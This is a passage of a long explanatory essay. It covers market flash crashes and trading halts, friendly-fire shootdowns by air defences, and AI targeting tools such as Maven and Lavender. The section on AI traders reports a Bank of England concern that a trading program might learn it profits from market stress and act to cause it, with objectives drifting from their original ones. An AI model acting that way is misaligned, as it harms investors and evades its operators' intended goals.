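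The investigators found no single cause. The amount on offer in the order books had shrunk in the hour before. During the twelve minutes, banks widened the gap between their buying and selling prices and for a while offered few or no bonds for sale. Fast trading firms kept their buying and selling prices close together but offered smaller amounts. Futures exchanges had circuit breakers, but the platforms for trading the bonds had none. The price recovered even though trading never stopped, which suggests that the five-second pause before the 2010 recovery may not have been the only cause of that recovery.

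Sterling fell 9 per cent against the dollar around midnight on 7 October 2016, then regained most of the loss. The currency market has no central exchange that could halt all trading. *New data sheds light on sterling flash crash* (2018), from Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, gives no firm answer on what started the fall, but shows that it went so far because dealers, mainly investment banks, nearly stopped trading. They normally traded about £32 million a second in contracts based on the sterling-dollar rate, but only £0.2 million during the crash. Hedge funds, asset managers and high-frequency traders did nearly all of the remaining trading, but there was too little of it to stop the fall.

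The FCA also estimated the effect of a feedback loop between the contracts and the currency itself. As the contracts became harder to trade, dealers could not use them to cover their risks in the currency, which made them less willing to trade the currency too. The FCA estimated that this made trading conditions in the currency 12 per cent worse than they would otherwise have been. By that estimate, most of the damage would have occurred without the loop. The figure excludes any feedback loops within each market.

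### When the halts got in the way

The price bands had their first severe test on 24 August 2015, after Asian markets fell overnight. They halted trading so often that they added to the disruption. The SEC's staff counted 1,278 halts, according to InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide* (2016), though an exchange executive quoted in Markets Media's *Exchanges Plan ‘Clearly Erroneous’ Revamp* (2016) put the number at 1,529. Of the 1,278 halts, 1,058 were in 327 exchange-traded products, mostly funds, an average of about three halts each.

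A dealer works out what such a fund is worth by adding up the prices of the shares in it. That morning, safeguards meant to prevent a disorderly start kept nearly half of the securities the funds held from trading when the New York Stock Exchange opened. The funds were already trading, but dealers had little to price them by. About a fifth of all the funds fell by 20 per cent or more, although the shares they held had lost much less. One financial adviser had placed orders to sell if his clients' funds fell 15 per cent, but the orders went through at a loss of about 30 per cent.

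The missing prices cannot be the whole explanation, because a large fund that tracks the Nasdaq 100 index also swung wildly even though every Nasdaq share opened on time. Gerig and Murphy compared 926 funds and found that those with the largest surges in trading were seven times as likely to pause as those with the smallest. The funds that normally moved most closely with the S&P 500 were 21 times as likely to pause as those that moved with it least. Investors rushing to sell American shares probably sold these funds first. The comparison cannot show who was selling, or how many of the sales came from programs.

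Reopening paused shares was also a weakness. ICI's *Traders, Start Your Engines*, from the fund industry's trade association, credits the post-2010 rules with moderating the market's fall that day but faults the exchanges for using different reopening procedures. Other exchanges could resume trading after ten minutes even if the share's home exchange had not yet found a price. Under the change described in the Federal Register's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Approving the Twelfth Amendment* (2017), trading cannot resume anywhere until the home exchange has reopened the share, however long that takes, and a new price band is in place. If a technical fault prevents the home exchange from reopening the share, the others may start without it, at first with a band three times as wide.

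In March 2020, as the pandemic spread, falling prices triggered the market-wide halt four times in ten days. It had been triggered only once before, in 1997. The law firm Sidley reports that on 9, 12 and 16 March prices rose slightly after the 15-minute halt, then fell again and ended the day lower still, and that on 18 March the index closed more than 5 per cent down. A halt can end a fall caused by a temporary shortage of buyers, but it can do little about one caused by bad news, though it may give people time to read the news. How far prices would have dropped without the halts is unknown.

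### A mistyped order and a wave of forced sales

On 2 May 2022 a Citigroup trader in London meant to sell $58 million of shares and mistakenly created an order for $444 billion. The bank's pre-trade limits blocked $255 billion of it. The trader dismissed a pop-up window that contained 711 warnings but showed only the first 18 lines, and the remaining $189 billion went to a program that sold $1.4 billion of shares across Europe before the trader cancelled the order. Stockholm's main index briefly fell by about 8 per cent. British regulators later fined the bank £61.6 million.

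The limits that blocked orders worked, but the warnings failed much as Knight's 97 emails had. The trader could at least cancel the order within minutes, because he knew which one it was. Selling gradually also helped, since a program that tried to sell the entire $189 billion at once would have left no time to notice the mistake.

Cryptocurrency exchanges had no market-wide trading halt on 10 October 2025, when President Donald Trump threatened a further 100 per cent tariff on Chinese goods. Many traders on these exchanges bet with borrowed money. Someone who puts up $1,000 to hold $10,000 of bitcoin loses the whole stake if the price falls by a tenth, so the exchange's software sells the bitcoin shortly before that point. These sales push the price down and trigger more sales, as portfolio insurance did in 1987. Within a day, exchanges had forcibly closed more than $19 billion of such bets,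 a record. On Binance, the largest exchange, some tokens that traders had pledged as security fell far below their price on other exchanges. The software valued the tokens at Binance's own price and closed bets that were still adequately covered. Binance later paid customers about $283 million in compensation.

### Halts in 2026

South Korea used its circuit breaker unusually often in 2026. On 26 June its exchange stopped trading for 20 minutes after the main index, the KOSPI, fell more than 8 per cent. The Korea Times' *Bourse operator issues circuit breaker for KOSPI on sharp fall* (2026) attributes the fall to investors taking profits on large technology companies and notes that the halt was the fifth of the year. The United States took more than two decades to reach five halts. South Korea's exchange halted trading again in the autumn, as reported in *South Korea’s KOSPI halts trade after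 8% wipeout on AI losses*. In the United States, the Dow lost 1,833 points in an early November sell-off that IBTimes UK's *Stock Markets Plunge as Dow Sheds 1,833 Points* (2026) links to fears about investment in AI.

Headlines about an "AI sell-off" refer to people's doubts about the value of AI companies. They are not evidence that AI programs did the selling or made it worse.

In October, Ashishkumar Chauhan, the head of India's National Stock Exchange, blamed trading programs for turmoil in the auction that sets closing prices. *NSE chief blames algos for India closing auction turmoil* (Lai, 2026) reports that he thinks traders should retrain their programs and stop asking the regulator to change the auction. Traders might answer that an exchange knows what programs its customers use and should test a new auction against them. Either approach could work, but neither will happen if each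 side waits for the other.

### AI traders that react alike

Central banks worry that many AI agents (programs that pursue a goal by making a series of their own decisions) could respond to the same event in the same way. In *Agents of change*, a speech on 30 June, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability urged central banks to prepare before "the next technology surprise" tests the system (Breeden, 2026). Computer Weekly quotes her warning that agents with similar responses could amplify price swings, especially if their objectives drift from the original ones. A year earlier, the Bank's Financial Policy Committee had raised the possibility that a program might learn that it profits from market stress and act to cause it.

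Breeden also thought it unrealistic to rely on a person to approve everything an agent does, according to a report carried by Euronext. The Bank is therefore considering circuit breakers or "kill switches" that would limit or stop trading across the market if faulty AI models caused a collapse. It is running simulations with the Bundesbank and the Bank for International Settlements to learn which features of an agent's design lead to herding. Members of parliament had accused the Bank of waiting to see what happened. The Bank rejected the charge in a letter, according to Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says It Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026).

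Most of the harm that people fear from AI in markets has not been observed. Tobias Adrian, who leads the International Monetary Fund's monitoring of the financial sector, calls the effect of AI on markets so far "evolutionary rather than disruptive". But in *The IMF says stronger oversight, better data, and deeper coordination are needed*, he reports the IMF's finding that some AI-based funds change their holdings much faster than traditional ones. He expects that future flash crashes may come less from coding errors and more from many systems reacting in parallel. The OECD's *Bank of England Warns of AI Trading Agents' Financial Risks* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents and hazards, likewise describes harm that could plausibly occur.

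Simulations suggest that the type of AI matters. In a working paper published by the ECB (2026), researchers compared programs that learn by trial and error with large language models. The trial-and-error programs coordinated well but were prone to something like a bank run, in which each one leaves because the others might. The language models ran less often, but they behaved unpredictably and differently from one another. On this evidence, identical reactions are more of a concern with the older trial-and-error methods than with language models. But a firm can't learn much from testing an unpredictable agent, which may do something else the next day. The simulations don't show how either kind would behave with real money, against people and ordinary programs.

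AI agents could all pull out of a market at once without being clever or faulty. Simple rules made share dealers' systems withdraw together in 2010, and bank dealers abandoned sterling together in 2016. If many firms build their agents on the same few models, the agents could do the same, even if each firm believes its strategy is its own. A kill switch would help against a program like Power Peg, which was trading for no reason. But it could do harm if it switched off agents that were buying while everyone else sold, so its operator would need to know within seconds which agents to stop, and Knight could not work that out even for its own account.

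### Why an exchange can stop and a missile battery cannot

An exchange can halt a falling market because it can make all its buyers and sellers wait, and the main drawback is delay. A missile crew can hold its own fire but cannot pause the attacker's missile. Trading pauses under the American price bands last at least five minutes, which is longer than the entire flight of the Al Samoud missiles that Iraq had in 2003.

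Exchanges can cancel a trade for a short time after it is made, as US exchanges did after the 2010 crash. They are reluctant to do so because the other party may already have acted on the trade, and they cancelled trades in only six of the stocks that Knight had bought and sold. The possibility of cancellation can also keep buyers away, as it did in 2010. In 2016 the fund industry was still complaining that the rules for cancelling trades did not match the price bands. The only comparable option in air defence is the abort command, which must be given during the seconds that the interceptor is in flight.

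The pre-trade limit is the market safeguard that best suits weapons, because it acts before the order is sent and doesn't wait for a person. The Patriot's Weapon Safe setting, which prevents any launch without explicit approval, is a limit of this kind, and a block on firing into a corridor reserved for friendly aircraft would be another. But a broker can set stricter limits than a missile battery can, because a wrongly rejected order can be fixed by phone and go through a few minutes later, while a battery that wrongly rejects a target may let a missile through.

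## Air defences that hit the wrong aircraft, 2020 to 2026

In January 2020 an Iranian missile crew shot down an airliner, and in December 2024 an American cruiser with the same Aegis combat system as Vincennes shot down one of the US Navy's own jets. By then, inquiries into the Vincennes and Patriot shootings had given armed forces plenty of advice on how to avoid hitting friendly and civilian aircraft. Iran had special reason to remember the Vincennes shooting of 1988, and the US Navy had spent years studying it.

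### Flight 752 and the misaligned launcher

At about two in the morning on 8 January 2020, Iran fired some 22 ballistic missiles at two bases in Iraq that housed American troops, in retaliation for a US drone strike that had killed General Qassem Soleimani five days earlier. Iran expected the Americans to strike back, so its Revolutionary Guard put mobile missile launchers around Tehran on the highest alert, but airliners kept flying. At 6.12 Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 took off from Tehran's main airport, and less than three minutes later the operator of one launcher fired at it. All 176 people on board died.

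The launcher was a Russian-made Tor-M1, a vehicle that carries its own radar and missiles with a range of 12 to 16 kilometres. Its crew has to align it with north so that directions on the screen match directions on the ground. According to the *PS752 Accident Investigation Factual Report* (Civil Aviation Organization of the Islamic Republic of Iran, 2020), the crew made a mistake in this procedure after moving the launcher, which made every bearing on the screen 107 degrees too high (Iran's final report gives 105). The airliner was approaching from a bearing of 143 degrees, to the south-east, where the airport is, but the screen showed it at 250 degrees, roughly south-west, as if it were coming from Iraq.

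The table gives the Iranian timings, converted to Tehran time. Each may be off by three seconds.

| Time (a.m.) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 6.13.56 | The operator detects the aircraft |
| 6.14.21 | He tries to report it to a coordination centre, but the message does not get through |
| 6.14.41 | He fires the first missile |
| 6.14.59 | The missile's fuse activates close to the aircraft |
| 6.15.11 | He sees the target still flying and fires a second missile |
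| 6.18.23 | The aircraft crashes |

Three days after the crash, the head of the Guard's aerospace force, Amir Ali Hajizadeh, said the operator had taken the airliner for a cruise missile and had "10 seconds" to decide. Iran's own timings put the launch 45 seconds after detection and 20 seconds after the failed message. Hajizadeh may have meant only the last part of the decision. Either way, the operator could not have waited long for an answer, because a cruise missile flying at about 250 metres a second would cross the launcher's whole range in roughly a minute.

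Iran's procedure did not allow an operator to fire if he could not reach the coordination centre. According to Iran, the operator could not reach it and fired anyway. Hajizadeh said the air-defence network had warned units of incoming cruise missiles several times that night, and that "fingers were hovering over buttons". No American missiles came. Since midnight, 21 flights had landed at the airport and nine had taken off, but the false warnings would have made a missile seem much more likely than it was.

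### Canada's objections

Fifty-five of the dead were Canadian citizens and 30 were permanent residents. A Government of Canada forensic team wrote *The Downing of Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752* (2021) with classified intelligence but no access to the launcher, its crew or its recorders. The team agreed with Iran on the central points. It thought the operator had probably mistaken the airliner for a hostile target, found the misalignment consistent with the evidence, and saw no sign that anyone had planned the shooting. But it objected to Iran blaming almost everything on one operator.

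The team's experts pointed out that a misaligned launcher still measures speed and climb correctly. An airliner climbing after take-off should not look much like a cruise missile, although the team did not know how precisely this launcher displayed altitude. Identification friend or foe (IFF) may not have helped. Russian IFF sets typically send queries in a different frequency band from the one airliners' transponders answer, so an airliner with a working transponder could fail to reply. The team could not establish whether this launcher had an IFF set.

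The Canadian team also argued that commanders had missed repeated chances to notice the misalignment. If earlier departures had also appeared to come from Iraq, the operator would have reported them, and a command post that knew the flight schedule should have seen that something was wrong. This argument holds only if the launcher was switched on when those flights left. Iran says the crew moved it 100 metres at 4.54 and kept it on standby until 6.07. The previous departure was at 5.39, so on Iran's account Flight 752 was the first airliner to take off in view of the misaligned radar. The team found it hard to believe that a launcher on the highest alert had stood idle for over an hour, and added that a crew does not normally need to realign a launcher after so short a move. Iran has not published records that would settle the matter.

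The failed message is also unexplained. Hajizadeh suggested jamming or a clogged network. The Canadians found no evidence of jamming and thought heavy message traffic during the alert had probably overloaded either the equipment or the people at the other end. They asked why the launcher had no second line of communication.

From about four that morning, Iran required airliners to get military approval before starting their engines, so that the air-defence network would know which aircraft were civilian. The military approved Flight 752 at 5.55, nearly twenty minutes before the launch. A military centre therefore knew about the flight, but nobody outside Iran knows whether it told the launcher's crew or their commanders. The operator needed that information within 45 seconds, over a failing network.

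An operator facing a missile attack can't control how much time there is to respond, but Iran chose when to fire at the bases in Iraq. It could have closed its airspace to civil flights first, which would have made the check unnecessary. Its military rated the risk of mistaking an airliner leaving Tehran for an enemy as "low". It cleared four air routes near the Iraqi border about three hours after the attack, and sent airlines no warning until after Flight 752 was shot down.

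Canada was seeking compensation from the Iranian state, so it had an interest in placing responsibility high up, and outsiders cannot check Canada's classified evidence. But several of its objections rest on Iran's own timeline, and Canada's independent accident investigators reached a similar view. Fox and Van Themsche (2021), in *Release of Iran's final safety investigation report into the downing of PS752*, called the misalignment plausible, but noted that Iran had provided no evidence for it and complained that the report did not explain why the missiles were fired. Ministers were blunter, saying in *Canada confirms receipt of Iran's Accident Investigation Final Report* (Government of Canada, 2021) that the Iranian report "has no hard facts or evidence".

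Iran's civil aviation body wrote in July 2020 that military measures had reduced the chance of a repeat to "an improbable level". It did not describe the measures, so outsiders cannot tell whether they work.

### Two jets returning to their carrier

The evidence on the Gettysburg shooting is far better, because the Navy published a 152-page investigation with names and penalties blacked out. In the early hours of 22 December 2024, the cruiser was in the Red Sea, directing the air defence of the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman and its escorts. The carrier's jets had attacked the Houthis, an armed movement that controls much of Yemen, and the Houthis had answered with drones and anti-ship cruise missiles sooner than the crew expected.

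TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* describes what two aircrews saw. The two-man crew of an F/A-18, coming in to land after refuelling other jets, saw the cruiser launch a missile and assumed it was aimed at a drone. Then it turned towards them. They ejected just before it hit, and rescuers later picked them up. About a minute behind them, a second F/A-18 crew saw the explosion and another missile coming. The pilot switched on the afterburners and kept a hand on the ejection handle. The missile passed one or two aircraft lengths behind the jet after its motor burned out.

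Gettysburg's crew mistook the first jet for a cruise missile. They also targeted a third F/A-18 but did not fire at it, according to Marine Corps Times. The captain decided to fire, so the system did not launch in automatic mode.

The crew had at least six ways of finding out what the aircraft were. All of them were in poor condition that night.

| Source of information | Its condition |
|---|---|
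| IFF | Intermittent faults, including old replies left on the screen and encrypted replies that did not appear |
| Link 16, the data link between ships and aircraft | Noticeably degraded for weeks; down for about three hours that evening |
| The cruiser's own radar | Reduced coverage until shortly before the shooting, because a helicopter was landing on the ship |
| Radar aircraft overhead | Trouble with its radar |
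| The flight plan | Not fully approved, and not sent to every unit; watchers on the cruiser believed all friendly aircraft had landed |
| Voice radio | Some messages unacknowledged; carrier and cruiser gave aircrews conflicting information |

Link 16 identifies friendly aircraft without a ship having to query them. Station HYPO's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown*, a commentary written before the investigation came out, explains that each jet automatically sends its position and identity to every ship on the link. A working link would have marked the F/A-18s as friendly, but operators on Gettysburg had labelled both jets "unknown".

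### Faults the watch did not know about

Several of the ship's operators told investigators that the IFF system often failed, but those on duty during the shooting did not know it was failing then. The Washington Times (2025) reports that the watch had changed while the jets were returning and that the new operators had not heard about the fault. Investigators blamed an "expectation and false belief" that IFF and Link 16 were working.

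An operator who knows about a fault should read a silent aircraft differently. Suppose that a missile never answers an IFF query and that a share $m$ of friendly aircraft appear on the screen without a valid reply. By Bayes' theorem,

$$\frac{P(\text{missile}\mid\text{no reply})}{P(\text{friendly}\mid\text{no reply})}=\frac{1}{m}\times\frac{P(\text{missile})}{P(\text{friendly})}$$

On a hypothetical night with ten friendly jets in the air for every missile, an object that does not reply has a 91 per cent chance of being a missile if the identification equipment loses one friendly reply in a hundred. If the equipment loses half of the friendly replies, the chance is 17 per cent. The screen looks the same in both cases, so an operator who does not know about the fault will be far too confident that the object is a missile.

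A second faulty source makes this worse. If the data link also loses half of the friendly aircraft, independently of the first source, a contact that neither source identifies as friendly is a missile only 29 per cent of the time. An operator who thinks that each source loses one friendly aircraft in a hundred will put the probability at 99.9 per cent.

The Tornado's crew in 2003 probably did not know that their IFF set was not working. In 2024 the fault was on the ship trying to identify the aircraft, and some of the ship's crew knew about it. Telling the next watch would have required no money or new software. It might also have made the captain's job harder, because a crew that distrusts its IFF during a missile attack has to identify each contact some other way, and most of the other ways were failing too.

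### "Stop shooting at us"

The strike group's lawyer was the first person on its staff to notice the error, after seeing friendly symbols on a track that the cruiser had reported as a cruise missile. Then someone said over the radio, "Stop shooting at us." According to Marine Corps Times, the battle watch captain, the officer in charge of the watch, gave no order to hold or cease fire for almost five minutes. Others called for a ceasefire, but TWZ reports that people on the cruiser ignored the calls or did not hear them.

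Gettysburg fired both missiles within about a minute, so only a very quick order could have spared the second jet. The delay mattered more for the third jet and for anyone else still in the air. As at Knight Capital in 2012, there was a way to stop, but in the confusion nobody used it in time.

The people involved had also had little practice together. Gettysburg had operated with the strike group on only seven of the 45 days before the shooting, and had rejoined the carrier three days before it. Its crew took no part in planning that day's attack on Yemen. One strike group official told investigators that a joint exercise before the deployment had lasted two days, too short to try something, fail and try again. When commanders reassigned jets from the attack to defence against drones and missiles, Gettysburg's captain was surprised enough to call his superiors. More aircraft were now flying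 near his ship, on tasks he had not expected.

### The captain and the software

The investigation held the captain responsible, calling his decision to fire "neither responsible nor prudent", but also found that action "at multiple levels" could have prevented it. The public summary in U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) lists three causes: too little joint training, too little "forceful backup" from the captain's crew, and poor cohesion across the group. It doesn't mention IFF, Link 16 or software.

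When the investigation came out, one official told reporters that the IFF problem "was not just a cruiser issue" and ran "across the board". Another said the Navy had spent more than $55 million since the shooting on correcting faults in Aegis, not all of them in IFF. The repairs were still under way a year after the shooting. The Navy also began 15 training initiatives.

The emphasis on people is defensible, because the software fault was not enough to cause the shooting by itself. More than 30 US warships had fought in the region, and if the fault was as widespread as officials said, many other crews worked with it without shooting down a friendly jet. Investigators also found "multiple data points" from which Gettysburg's crew should have known that the aircraft were friendly.

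But the same facts show how much the fleet was relying on its crews. Any ship with the fault could lose a friendly aircraft's identity during an attack, and the aircraft's safety then depended on somebody noticing. Replacing one captain would not have fixed the other ships. The $55 million better indicates what the Navy thought it had to repair, and the public summary is misleading because it omits the equipment.

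Vice Admiral George Wikoff, who commanded US naval forces in Europe and Africa, accepted part of the blame when he signed off the investigation. He wrote that he had failed to assess the total risk from the state of the equipment and the group's lack of practice, and that assessing it would have encouraged a more questioning attitude. The captain left the ship about a month after the shooting. The Washington Times describes this as the end of a standard two-year tour, and the Navy has refused to say whom it punished or how. Some of the aircrew had already told squadron mates what happened, and their accounts reached social media. Investigators found that the aircrew were upset because they saw nobody correcting the problem.

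### What had become of the 2003 recommendations

The Defense Science Board and others had asked for several changes after the Patriot shootings. Some concerned only the Army's Patriot units, but the changes to identification friend or foe (IFF) and shared tracking affected every service.

| Change sought after 2003 | Position by the end of 2024 |
|---|---|
| More operator control over Patriot launches | Done: the Weapon Safe setting requires approval of each engagement |
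| Training crews to question the computer | Partly done: courses covered the 2003 shootings, but the Army made little use of a better training method |
| Reliable IFF | Not achieved: the Navy had a newer encrypted mode, Mode 5, but Gettysburg did not always display its replies |
| Reliable sharing of tracks between units | Not achieved on Gettysburg, where Link 16 kept failing |
| Protected return routes for aircraft | Unclear: on Gettysburg, not every unit had the plan for that night's flights |
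| An IFF check after every RAF take-off and cockpit warnings of all IFF failures | Unclear: no public confirmation |

The Army completed the change that it could make within a single weapon. The unfinished changes require equipment on many ships, aircraft and batteries to work together, and no single programme office controls all that equipment. Officials have admitted that the fault ran across the fleet, which suggests that Gettysburg was not a rare exception, although one ship's experience cannot show how reliable IFF had become in general.

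A person decided to fire on both Flight 752 and the F/A-18, so more operator control would not have saved either aircraft. The Navy had long taught its crews that equipment fails, yet Gettysburg's watch assumed that its own was working. In both cases, it would have been more useful to tell the person about to fire what somebody else already knew, such as a flight's clearance or a fault in the IFF set.

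### The losses of 2026

On 2 March 2026, in the first days of the US war with Iran, three American F-15E jets went down over Kuwait. All six crew members ejected safely. *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026), a statement from US Central Command, says that "Kuwaiti air defenses" shot the jets down by mistake during an attack by Iranian aircraft, missiles and drones. Many people took "air defenses" to mean a missile battery on the ground.

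Two days later the Wall Street Journal, citing three unnamed people who knew of early reports on the incident, reported that a single Kuwaiti F/A-18 had shot down all three jets with three missiles. TWZ (2026) could not confirm the story but found it plausible. Video showed one jet falling with its tail fins gone and its engines on fire, which looks more like damage from a small missile fired from behind than from a large one fired from the ground. If the missiles were heat-seeking, the American crews might have had no warning. The Aviationist's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Allegedly Involved in F-15E Friendly Fire Incident* (2026) contrasts this report with the official statement, although a fighter on patrol against drones could also count as part of a country's air defences. Central Command said it was investigating, but no official finding on the cause has followed.

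In the second case, an American F-16 went down near the Strait of Hormuz on 4 December 2026. Its pilot ejected and survived. *Another American aircraft brought down US F-16 jet near Strait of Hormuz* (Pitas and Lang, 2026) reports Central Command's first public explanation, given two days later. The preliminary assessment blames "incorrect targeting" by another American aircraft, after Iranian forces had launched drones and missiles at shipping and US forces. Iranian officials had already said that an American aircraft was responsible. *U.S. military explains cause of F16 crash over the Middle East* (Toropin, 2026) cites an unnamed US official who confirmed that American forces had fired on the jet. Whether they hit it directly is unclear, according to *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after ‘incorrect targeting’* (Slayton, 2026). A full investigation has begun.

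The Pentagon announced on the same day that it would replace the term "friendly fire" with "incorrect targeting". The new term does not make it clearer who or what misidentified the aircraft.

In both cases the responsible governments accept that friendly forces were to blame. They have not said what the attackers saw on their displays, whether IFF and data links were working, or whether a controller or a computer had labelled the aircraft as hostile. The known facts fit two explanations. The pilot may have misidentified the aircraft by eye, an error that does not depend on automation. Or the pilot may have fired because a data link showed a hostile symbol, in which case the mistake began with an automated system or with whoever entered the symbol.

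Some commentators linked the F-15E losses to AI before either government had explained them. New Lines' *A friendly fire incident in Kuwait points to the peril of AI* did so within days, though it acknowledged that there was no official explanation yet. Neither government has since published anything that supports the link. The Navy took almost a year to release its findings on Gettysburg, and before then few people outside the service could have known that a faulty IFF system was involved.

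## AI systems that help choose targets, 2021 to 2026

US forces openly used AI to find and prepare ground targets in the war in which the F-15Es went down over Kuwait. The Israeli military had already used similar software in Gaza.

Unlike an automatic weapon, AI decision support leaves the decision to attack to a person, as a Patriot does in semi-automatic mode. An air-defence crew has perhaps a minute to judge an approaching object, whereas a targeting staff may approve an attack on a building years after somebody entered it in a database. The missile will fly to those coordinates whatever stands there now. An error can go unnoticed for years, but the staff also have far more time to find it.

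### From a drone image to a strike order

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 because its drones recorded more video than its analysts could watch. Google left the project in 2018 after its employees protested, and the data company Palantir became the main industry partner. Palantir's Maven Smart System had more than 20,000 users in May 2025, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* by CSIS, a Washington research institute. By September 2026 it had over 100,000, according to Harper's *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (2026).

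In CSIS's account of Maven, a computer-vision model, software trained to recognise objects in images, scans video from a drone or satellite and draws a yellow box around a possible target. An analyst confirms or rejects the label. Maven shows the object on a map with other intelligence, such as radar signals and documents. In 2024 the version used by Central Command, which runs US operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 sources. If the user selects the object as a target, another program ranks the aircraft and other weapons that could hit it, based on distance, fuel and time to strike. The user picks one, orders the strike and watches the result on the same screen.

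Several people are supposed to take part in planning a strike. According to Forecast International's *AI in Iran* (2026) and Defense One (2026), a commander first sets out options, which depend on a target database. A specialist matches each target with a munition, a lawyer advises the commander on the consequences, and planners turn the result into orders for individual units. Fixed sites such as bases go through a slower process. Albergotti's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (2026) explains that Central Command has compiled a list of these sites over decades, that military lawyers examine the list, and that reviewers look at each target again 24 to 48 hours before a strike. The Pentagon has so far used AI mostly to find unknown or moving targets.

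The first label Maven gives an object is often wrong. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) cites 2024 data in which Maven identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts. In bad conditions its accuracy fell below 30 per cent. These figures are for labels on a screen, and an analyst should reject many of the wrong ones before anyone plans a strike. The software has probably improved since, but CSIS gives no newer accuracy figure.

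There is much more evidence about speed. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, about 20 soldiers using Maven matched the performance of a targeting cell with more than 2,000 staff in the 2003 Iraq war. Since late 2024 Maven has also included Anthropic's large language model Claude, which lets staff question the data in ordinary language and look for patterns across thousands of detections. An unnamed intelligence official told the journalist Katrina Manson that language models made targeting five times faster, in addition to a tenfold gain from computer vision. CSIS concludes that Maven can speed up decisions without loss of rigour or judgement, but the measurements it cites are all of speed and output.

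### Gospel and Lavender

Israel's military used a system called Gospel, which recommends buildings and other structures to attack, during the fighting in Gaza in May 2021. Aviv Kochavi, who led the military at the time, said in 2023 that Israel had once produced about 50 targets a year in Gaza, and that the machine produced 100 in a day, half of which Israel attacked. In November 2023 the military wrote on its website that Gospel made recommendations to a human researcher, and that the goal was a complete match between the machine's recommendation and the person's identification. A high rate of agreement could mean that the machine is accurate or that the researchers accept whatever it recommends.

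Lavender reportedly rates people, which is more contentious. Most of what outsiders know about it comes from an April 2024 investigation by the journalist Yuval Abraham for +972 Magazine and Local Call, based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war. The officers said Lavender scored most of Gaza's population from 1 to 100 on how likely each person was to belong to the armed wing of Hamas or Islamic Jihad. Early in the war it marked as many as 37,000 people. One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to check that the target was a man. The officers said commanders had approved this use of Lavender after staff checked a sample of several hundred people and found that the system was right about 90 per cent of the time.

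The Israeli military denied using any AI system that identifies terrorists or predicts whether a person is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of people eligible for attack, and said that analysts had to examine each target independently. The military and the officers agree that Lavender exists and that analysts use it, but they disagree about whether it scores people and how carefully anyone checks the result. The officers' anonymous accounts are detailed and consistent, but no outside body has examined the software or the sample.

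If the reported error rate held for everyone Lavender marked, about 3,700 of the 37,000 were not fighters. Because Gaza had roughly 2.3 million people, wrongly marking only about one harmless person in 600 would still have put thousands on the list. The officers also said that staff lowered the threshold score when commanders demanded more targets, in which case the 90 per cent figure would no longer have applied.

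The 20-second check could not have caught most of the mistakes the officers described. They said Lavender sometimes marked police officers, rescue workers, relatives of fighters and people who shared a fighter's name, and many of these were men. A longer review would have helped only if the analyst had looked at evidence Lavender had not already used.

The officers blamed commanders for much of the killing. They said the military accepted 15 to 20 civilian deaths for each junior fighter it killed in the first weeks. The military says it weighs expected civilian harm separately for each strike. If the officers are right, even a perfectly accurate Lavender would have led to many civilian deaths.

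### Thirteen thousand targets in Iran

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. US forces used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, which CSIS calls ten times what was possible before Maven. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that, by the White House's count, US forces struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days. That is an average of about 340 a day.

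Officials spoke openly, in general terms, about the role of AI. On 11 March Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said AI tools sifted vast amounts of data in seconds so that leaders could decide "faster than the enemy can react". A day later Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, told a Palantir conference that commanders could now go from finding a target to striking it in one system instead of the eight or nine they had once needed.

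It is less clear how many of the targets AI proposed. The Decoder repeats a report that Claude suggested about 1,000 on the first day. The New York Times (2026) wrote that Claude does not create targets directly but works with Maven to point out places of interest to intelligence officers. Many of the first day's targets were probably bases and command posts that had been on Central Command's list for years. If so, the software mainly helped staff rank them and assign weapons. The tenfold increase also depended on having enough aircraft and missiles to hit so many places at once, so it does not measure the effect of the software alone.

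### The school at Minab

On the first day of the Iran war, a US Tomahawk missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) gives the death toll as 156 civilians, 120 of them children. Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 adults were killed.

The school stood beside a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard and had once been part of it. Satellite images show that a fence separated the two between 2013 and 2016, and that the school later had its own entrances, a painted sports field and pink and blue walls. In March, people briefed on the military's preliminary inquiry told The New York Times that the Defense Intelligence Agency still listed the building as a military target. Officers at Central Command used this outdated information to set the missile's coordinates.

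Later reports described two missed chances to correct the error. According to The Decoder's summary of a Los Angeles Times report, an analyst had noted changes at the site in 2019, but the note never reached the people planning the strike because the systems did not share information. KEYT reports that, according to CNN's sources, senior commanders also bypassed warnings that intelligence on possible targets in Iran was badly out of date, for "expediency", in a rush to supply targets at the start of the war. The warnings were built into the platform on which staff developed targets, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*. Unlike the staff at Knight Capital, who had not read the 97 warning emails, these commanders reportedly knew about the warnings and went ahead.

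Investigators considered whether an AI model or another data program had caused the mistake, but officials told The New York Times that this was unlikely and that human error was the probable cause. Klare writes that the school had been on an "AI-generated target list" but also calls AI's role unclear, and people briefed on the inquiry did not describe the list that way. O'Connor includes "over-reliance on AI" among the reported causes but does not say what staff relied on it for. On the published evidence, the error came from an old database entry that people failed to check.

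AI may still have contributed by making it possible to strike so many targets so quickly. Defense One argues the strike shows Maven moving faster than people can validate each step. The reported rush fits this argument, but militaries made the same mistake long before Maven. In 1999 the CIA used outdated maps to pick a target in Belgrade, and military planners assumed the agency had verified it. The resulting strike hit the Chinese embassy and killed three people.

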